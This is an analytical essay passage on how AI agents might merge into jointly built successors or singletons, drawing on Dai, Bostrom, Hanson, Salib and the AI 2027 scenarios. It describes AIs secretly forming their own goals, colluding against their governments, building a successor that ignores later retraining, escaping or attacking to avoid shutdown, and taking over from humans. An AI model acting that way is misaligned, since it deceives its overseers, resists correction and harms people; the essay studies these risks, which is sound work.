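Better verification can't remove the underlying problem, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. In the star-system example, A and B could prove what code they run and share every relevant fact. Each would then know that the other wouldn't give way, but it would be too late to change either commitment. They couldn't merge either, because they would have to agree on weights for their successor. They could still use a safe Pareto improvement to make the conflict less destructive, but only if neither had committed to punish the other with war whatever the consequences.

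Some agents might behave this way without having made a commitment. Clifton describes an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish its rival forever than accept a worse split. Two such agents that preferred different splits would fight as if they had bound themselves to incompatible demands, and no outcome would be better for both than fighting.

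## Is the jointly built successor a guardian under another name?

Two agents that have committed to incompatible demands may be unable to back down, whereas a single agent has no rival to make demands of. This is a good reason to merge early, before anyone has made a commitment. But if the successor has no rival, nobody outside it can overrule it afterwards.

Dai suggested in 2008 that a whole society of AIs might become a singleton in this way. Bostrom, who introduced the term, defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

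A successor that held everything the parties used to own would fit this definition, as long as no outsider could threaten it. It would also be strong enough to make every party keep its agreements, so it would have the power of a guardian. But a singleton can take other forms. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a moral code whose followers favour one another. Once enough agents follow the code, the others gain by adopting it too. If the code then coordinates behaviour across the whole world, the result is a singleton without a ruler. A world of FairBots, each cooperating only with programs that will cooperate in return, would be a step towards this kind of singleton. A full merger would instead put one agent in charge of everything.

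### Who supervises the last merger?

Dai noticed that when groups adopt shared values under a neutral supervisor, none is left to supervise once only two blocs remain. The problem probably starts earlier. Suppose blocs A, B and C own 100 star systems each, and A and B ask C to check that they have adopted the same values. If C does this honestly, it will face a bloc with 200 systems, so it would do better to sabotage the process or insist on joining. If all three join at once, no outsider is left to check them. So neutral supervisors are easy to find only while the merging groups are small compared with the rest of the world.

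Secure joint construction avoids this problem because the two sides watch each other build. But it doesn't provide anyone to watch the successor after both sides have shut down.

Bostrom argues that a state that goes bad does limited damage because other states exist. They may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and better technology may leak in from abroad. Successful neighbours also give its reformers a model. None of this helps against a bad singleton, which might last forever with good enough surveillance. Bostrom still thought that a singleton would probably form eventually, and that a good one could prevent arms races and a wasteful rush to colonise space.

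### Why the successor might be safer than a sovereign

Hobbes's sovereign was a person or an assembly, with interests its subjects didn't share, such as enriching relatives. A successor that wants only a combination of what the parties want has no separate interests, so it gains nothing by robbing them. The parties also have to trust it only once, when they check its design, while a sovereign's subjects take a new risk with each new ruler.

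The strength of the last argument depends on whether the parties can correct a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 successive guardians has a 1% chance of turning on the parties, and that a successor has a 5% chance of having the wrong goals. The chance that at least one guardian turns is about 63%, so the successor looks much safer. But if the parties can remove nine out of ten bad guardians, the chance of a lasting disaster from the guardians falls to about 10%.

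The 5% risk for the successor is also too low if its goals can drift. If it rewrites itself 1,000 times, with a 0.01% chance of corrupting its goals each time, the total risk rises to about 14%. If nobody can correct the successor, it therefore has to be much more reliable than a removable guardian.

### A 60–40 merger that goes wrong

Suppose group A wants as many happy people as possible, and group B wants the universe left mostly wild. Together they own 100 star systems, half of which have native life. The groups' agents merge into a successor, which sets aside 60 systems for people and 40 for wilderness. The old agents have shut down, but the groups still exist.

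B then discovers a mistake in the successor's record of B's values. B used "wild" to mean places where living things carry on undisturbed, but the record defines it only as "untouched". The successor has settled people in most of the systems that have life. Of the 40 systems it set aside for B, 30 are bare rock, which B considers worthless.

A's people would be just as happy in the lifeless systems, though moving them would leave A worse off by the equivalent of 5 systems. The move would be worth 30 systems to B. But the successor judges plans by its record, which gives B a score of 40 both before and after the move. By that measure the move hurts A and helps nobody, so the successor leaves everyone where they are.

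If the groups had stayed separate, B could have offered A its 30 lifeless systems for 30 living ones, plus 6 more systems to compensate A for moving. B would have ended up with 34 living systems instead of 10, and A with the equivalent of 61 systems instead of 60. After the merger, B owns nothing to offer.

The designers could instead build a successor that treats its record as fallible evidence of what B wants. It would consider B's complaints, but this would give B a reason to invent them. If the successor took B's word, B could announce every few years that it needed more systems, and A would soon do the same. The successor could look for evidence of what B meant when it agreed to the merger. This is a reasonable way to handle a recording error, because B's intention at the time is a matter of fact.

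It is different if a group changes its mind. Suppose that after 200 years, B's descendants care more about science than wilderness and want to fill their 40 systems with laboratories. The successor refuses. B's founders might have been delighted, since they may have merged partly to protect the wilderness from later generations. An AI that cares only about paperclips would see any change in its values as damage, so it loses nothing by making them permanent. But human groups often change their minds, and many people are glad that their ancestors couldn't decide their values for them.

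Dai's 2008 post contains a possible remedy. He had argued that some of an intelligence's goals, such as answering philosophical questions, don't fit the model of an agent that maximises something. He suggested that it might achieve those goals first, leaving only goals that do fit. By this reasoning, a group that is unsure of its values should work them out before it merges, though the others may merge without it if it waits too long.

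B could also find that the weights were wrong. Perhaps it accepted 40% because A had exaggerated its strength, and an honest bargain would have given them 50 systems each. B would then have lost 10 systems permanently. But permanence also protects B, because the merger fixes its share before A grows stronger. This removes the reason for war in Fearon's model of shifting power. If B could reopen the deal because A had bluffed, A would want to reopen it once it was strong enough to demand 80 systems.

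### Keeping a way out

The simplest safeguard is a right to leave. If B could take back its 40 systems, it could trade with A for living ones. But A could leave too, and would be most tempted to when it had become strong enough to conquer B. The successor could refuse to release a party that was planning an attack, but it would then be judging and restraining the parties as a guardian does. A right to leave would also make the successor less efficient, because it would have to avoid any reorganisation it couldn't easily undo.

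The groups could also review the successor's record at fixed times and change the successor only if both agree. Both would gain from the exchange in which B gives up 6 systems to correct the mistake. But A could hold out for 29, since B would still end up with 11 living systems instead of 10. A joint veto therefore protects A's share well but lets A demand almost everything B would gain from the correction. The groups must also understand the successor well enough to notice mistakes, and a superintelligent successor might persuade them to drop their complaints.

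The parties could also avoid creating a single decision-maker. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter on how humans and AIs could cooperate, takes the United States Constitution as a model. The framers gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against each other, accepting slower government in return for a lower risk of tyranny. The chapter recommends a similar system for AIs, in which many agents with different goals trade and make requests under a few simple rules and hold each other in check.

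The chapter also warns that people may start a war merely because they expect somebody else to take over the world. A merger carries the same danger, since a third power that sees A and B building a successor might attack before they finish.

Dividing control gives up some of the gains from merging, and the parties still need a reason to follow the rules. The Foresight Institute answers that a small player among many benefits from the framework and so wants to preserve it. This argument is much less convincing when two or three large players own nearly everything, because any one of them might hope to do better by overturning the rules.

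Distance makes divided control harder still. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of two distant traders, Andy and Earl. Earl has spent 2 million years running "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, as his side of a deal. If he then learns that Andy has cheated, he can stop, but Andy has already had 2 million years of benefit. The news may take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners. Forethought proposes that every probe sent to settle another star carry an AI that watches the settlers.

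Each settlement could then pursue its own values while the watchman protected everyone's property. The watchman is still a guardian, though one with a narrow job. Bostrom had pointed out that a singleton might also enforce a few background conditions and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. Such a singleton would interfere less with B's descendants than a successor that ran everything, because the descendants could build laboratories in their own systems.

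### Would the law protect those left out?

In the cases discussed so far, everyone affected by the merger is a party to it. Humans might not be, if AIs with other goals control most of the resources and merge among themselves.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* that humans should care less about what future robots value and more about whether they obey the law. People who have to move abroad want a country where they can prosper without fear of theft or violence, and they don't usually check how its citizens answered a survey about values. Hanson wrote that once robots are vastly more capable than humans, humans will be like people choosing where to retire. They will have few useful skills to offer, so they will mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If robots use the same law with humans as they use among themselves, humans could live comfortably for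 a long time in a strange and very rich world.

This is plausible because the robots themselves need law. A robot that relied on contracts with other robots might not want to set a precedent by seizing a retired human's house.

Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same laws as humans. He therefore thought that preserving today's legal institutions to protect humans would probably be futile. He also objected that even if many humans survived in comfortable retirement, most of what the universe could have offered would still be wasted.

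AIs may not have to merge to leave humans out. One commenter compared humans to the peoples that Europeans colonised. European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided up much of the world more or less peacefully. The commenter argued that a Native American would have been disastrously wrong to expect the laws that kept the peace among Europeans to protect the tribes too if they registered as nations and signed treaties. Similarly, AIs with different designs, owners and goals might compete fiercely and still agree on how to divide what humans have.

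The comparison is a serious problem for Hanson's proposal, because the Europeans had plenty of law but lost little by refusing to apply it to people too weak to insist. Humans would be safer if the AIs couldn't easily separate their agreements with each other from their agreements with humans, for example because the same courts and records handled both. But AIs clever enough to run the world could presumably build a second set of courts and records.

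A reader who summarised Dai's post for a newsletter did not accept that AI would make law obsolete. This reader started from the assumption that AI would continue existing trends. Most technologies hadn't disrupted the way conflict resolution had developed over centuries, so the reader expected cooperation to improve without a sharp break. That assumption is fair for AIs that are only a little better than humans at making deals, but weaker for agents that can copy themselves and build joint successors, which no earlier technology allowed.

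### Giving AIs a stake in the law

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is more specific than Hanson's. Salib told Filan that they would give sufficiently capable AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. At present an AI is the property of its developer. A developer who finds that the AI has the wrong goals will probably shut it down or retrain it, and either would be very bad for those goals. The AI therefore has a reason to escape or attack first.

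Without legal rights, an AI can't count on trade as an alternative. If it earned money and its developer emptied its digital wallet, the law would treat the money as the developer's. With rights, it could trade its work for computing time and sue the developer for breaking the deal. Salib expects small, repeated trades like this to give an AI a stake in peace.

Mergers could undermine this plan, which only works for AIs weak enough to fear humans. Ten such AIs could merge into one strong enough to win a war with few losses. The successor would also have less reason to keep the courts, since it wouldn't need them to settle disputes among the original ten. Governments could limit mergers between AIs, as they do for companies, but they would have to enforce the limit against AIs that all wanted to merge.

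### Is an AI with an off-switch a bad partner?

Dai doubted that an AI under human control could merge with one that isn't, so humans might not be able to count on such an AI to represent them in a merger. He argued that an approach to AI safety can keep an AI competitive only if it preserves the AI's ability to coordinate with other AIs.

A merger may still be possible. In the earlier bargain between the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI, the thumbtack AI expected 36% of the universe from a war and 41% from a merger. Suppose the paperclip AI's human makers keep a switch that can stop the successor, and a shutdown would leave the thumbtack AI with nothing. Merging is still better than war for the thumbtack AI if the chance of a shutdown is below about 12%. Above that, it would want a larger share to make up for the risk.

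The makers could offer to limit the switch to the part of the successor that makes paperclips. That would satisfy the thumbtack AI, but the makers could no longer stop the whole successor if it went wrong. An off-switch therefore makes a deal harder to reach, and how much harder depends on how likely the humans are to use it. AIs that expect humans to dislike what they do would demand the most in return for accepting it.

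### Whom does a treaty AI serve?

*AI 2027* is a detailed fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project, a group led by Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. Both of its endings include a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1.

In the ending where the race continues, the leading American and Chinese AIs have each secretly developed their own goals. After an arms race, they propose a single successor to replace them both. The governments believe it will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design it together, and the countries install it under international monitoring.

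The countries replace their old AIs in stages, which partly solves the problem of a half-finished transfer. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power and has switched 30 of them to the new AI. If America breaks the treaty, its remaining 70 units face China's 100 and the 30 converted units on American territory. The converted units serve the treaty rather than either country, so a delay on one side doesn't give the other extra forces. Either side could hide a few data centres, but once most of its machines run the new AI, those machines will help find the hidden ones.

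All this makes the agreement very hard to break, but the governments have misunderstood it. Consensus-1 is a real compromise between the two AIs, and it inherits the distorted goals of both. It treats humans well for a while out of caution, then kills nearly all of them in 2030 to make room for factories.

In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI is loyal to the committee that controls it, but the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of outer space. The AIs write a public treaty as a decoy and build a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the secret deal, whatever orders or retraining it receives later. The American AI tells the White House everything, while the Chinese AI tells its government only about the treaty. Two years later, the AIs help overthrow the Chinese leadership.

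*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a follow-up scenario based on the state of the industry in early 2026, describes a negotiation among three AIs. Two have their own goals, and the third mostly serves the United States. The two disloyal AIs would probably lose a war, but the American AI wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather accept a small share than risk everything. The disloyal AIs therefore get 75% of space, and the United States and its allies get 25%. The three AIs design Consensus-1, which enforces the division impartially. Humanity survives but permanently loses three-quarters of its potential future.

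These are stories, and the AI Futures Project didn't recommend either ending of *AI 2027*. They still show where a merger could go wrong even if its mechanism works perfectly. In all three endings, Consensus-1 serves the agents that designed it, and it serves a human group only where that group's own agent was loyal. International inspectors could confirm which AI the chips were running, but they had to rely on other AIs to learn its goals.

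The successor's aims come from the parties only in a limited sense. If the parties are the AIs, the humans behind them are outsiders unless each AI represents its group faithfully. Joint construction can't correct for a disloyal AI, which can follow every step honestly and still help build a successor with the wrong aims for its group.

### Joint national projects

Countries could try to cooperate before their AIs are able to make deals for them. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a laboratory, perhaps called OpenSeek, that would combine leading researchers from both countries. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The countries would also get roughly equal shares of the computing power for running the models, because the best model is little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

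Goldstein and Salib think this would work better than disarmament. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something more useful, but giving up advanced AI would also mean losing new medicines and economic growth. AI is also easy to share, since a copy costs almost nothing. Sharing requires trust, though, because either country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. If the joint laboratory is the best in the world, both can be confident that they have the latest technology.

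This arrangement merges research but leaves the two powers separate. Neither country has to hand over its army or agree on a combined set of values, and each would keep its own version if the partnership ended. But the countries still need to deter each other, and each has to make sure the other isn't secretly running a better laboratory. Because both versions come from one base model, a hidden flaw in its goals could affect both countries at once, which is one of the dangers of a singleton.

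The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has since proposed an arrangement without a joint laboratory, called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" involving several companies in several countries.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would inspect each other's data centres, which the AI Futures Project thinks could account for 98.5% of existing AI chips. Companies would continue to train their own models, below a capability limit that the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AIs were about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those AIs to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

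Another account of the plan, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes a cautious decade in which the countries keep the process reversible. Plan A doesn't rely on the treaty lasting forever. Alexander points out that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lapsed after a few decades, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could also use its hidden chips to build a dangerous AI, though the AI Futures Project estimates that this would take more than a decade.

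Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are safe, they would therefore give AIs the final say over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and other leaders would still make policy, but an AI would refuse if somebody tried to stage a coup or launch nuclear weapons for no reason. The AI would be a guardian by design, but unlike with Dai's successor, humans would spend years testing the AIs before the handover and keep control of ordinary decisions afterwards. The handover is the most important step, and it may also be the least reversible, because it would be hard to take the weapons back from an AI that didn't want to return them.

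Opinions differ on how much countries should centralise AI development before that point. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a coalition of democracies, partly because its members would probably insist on checks and balances. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* guesses that a single project would do more harm than good by concentrating power, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

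The sceptic who had expected AIs to get better at coordinating only gradually had a similar worry about global rules to pause AI. If the danger is a central power that could dominate the world, worldwide controls might not help, because they could become such a power. Dai thought the future was about as likely to go badly because power stays divided as because it is centralised. If division were the cause, a singleton would have been one of the best ways to prevent the disaster, or even the only way.
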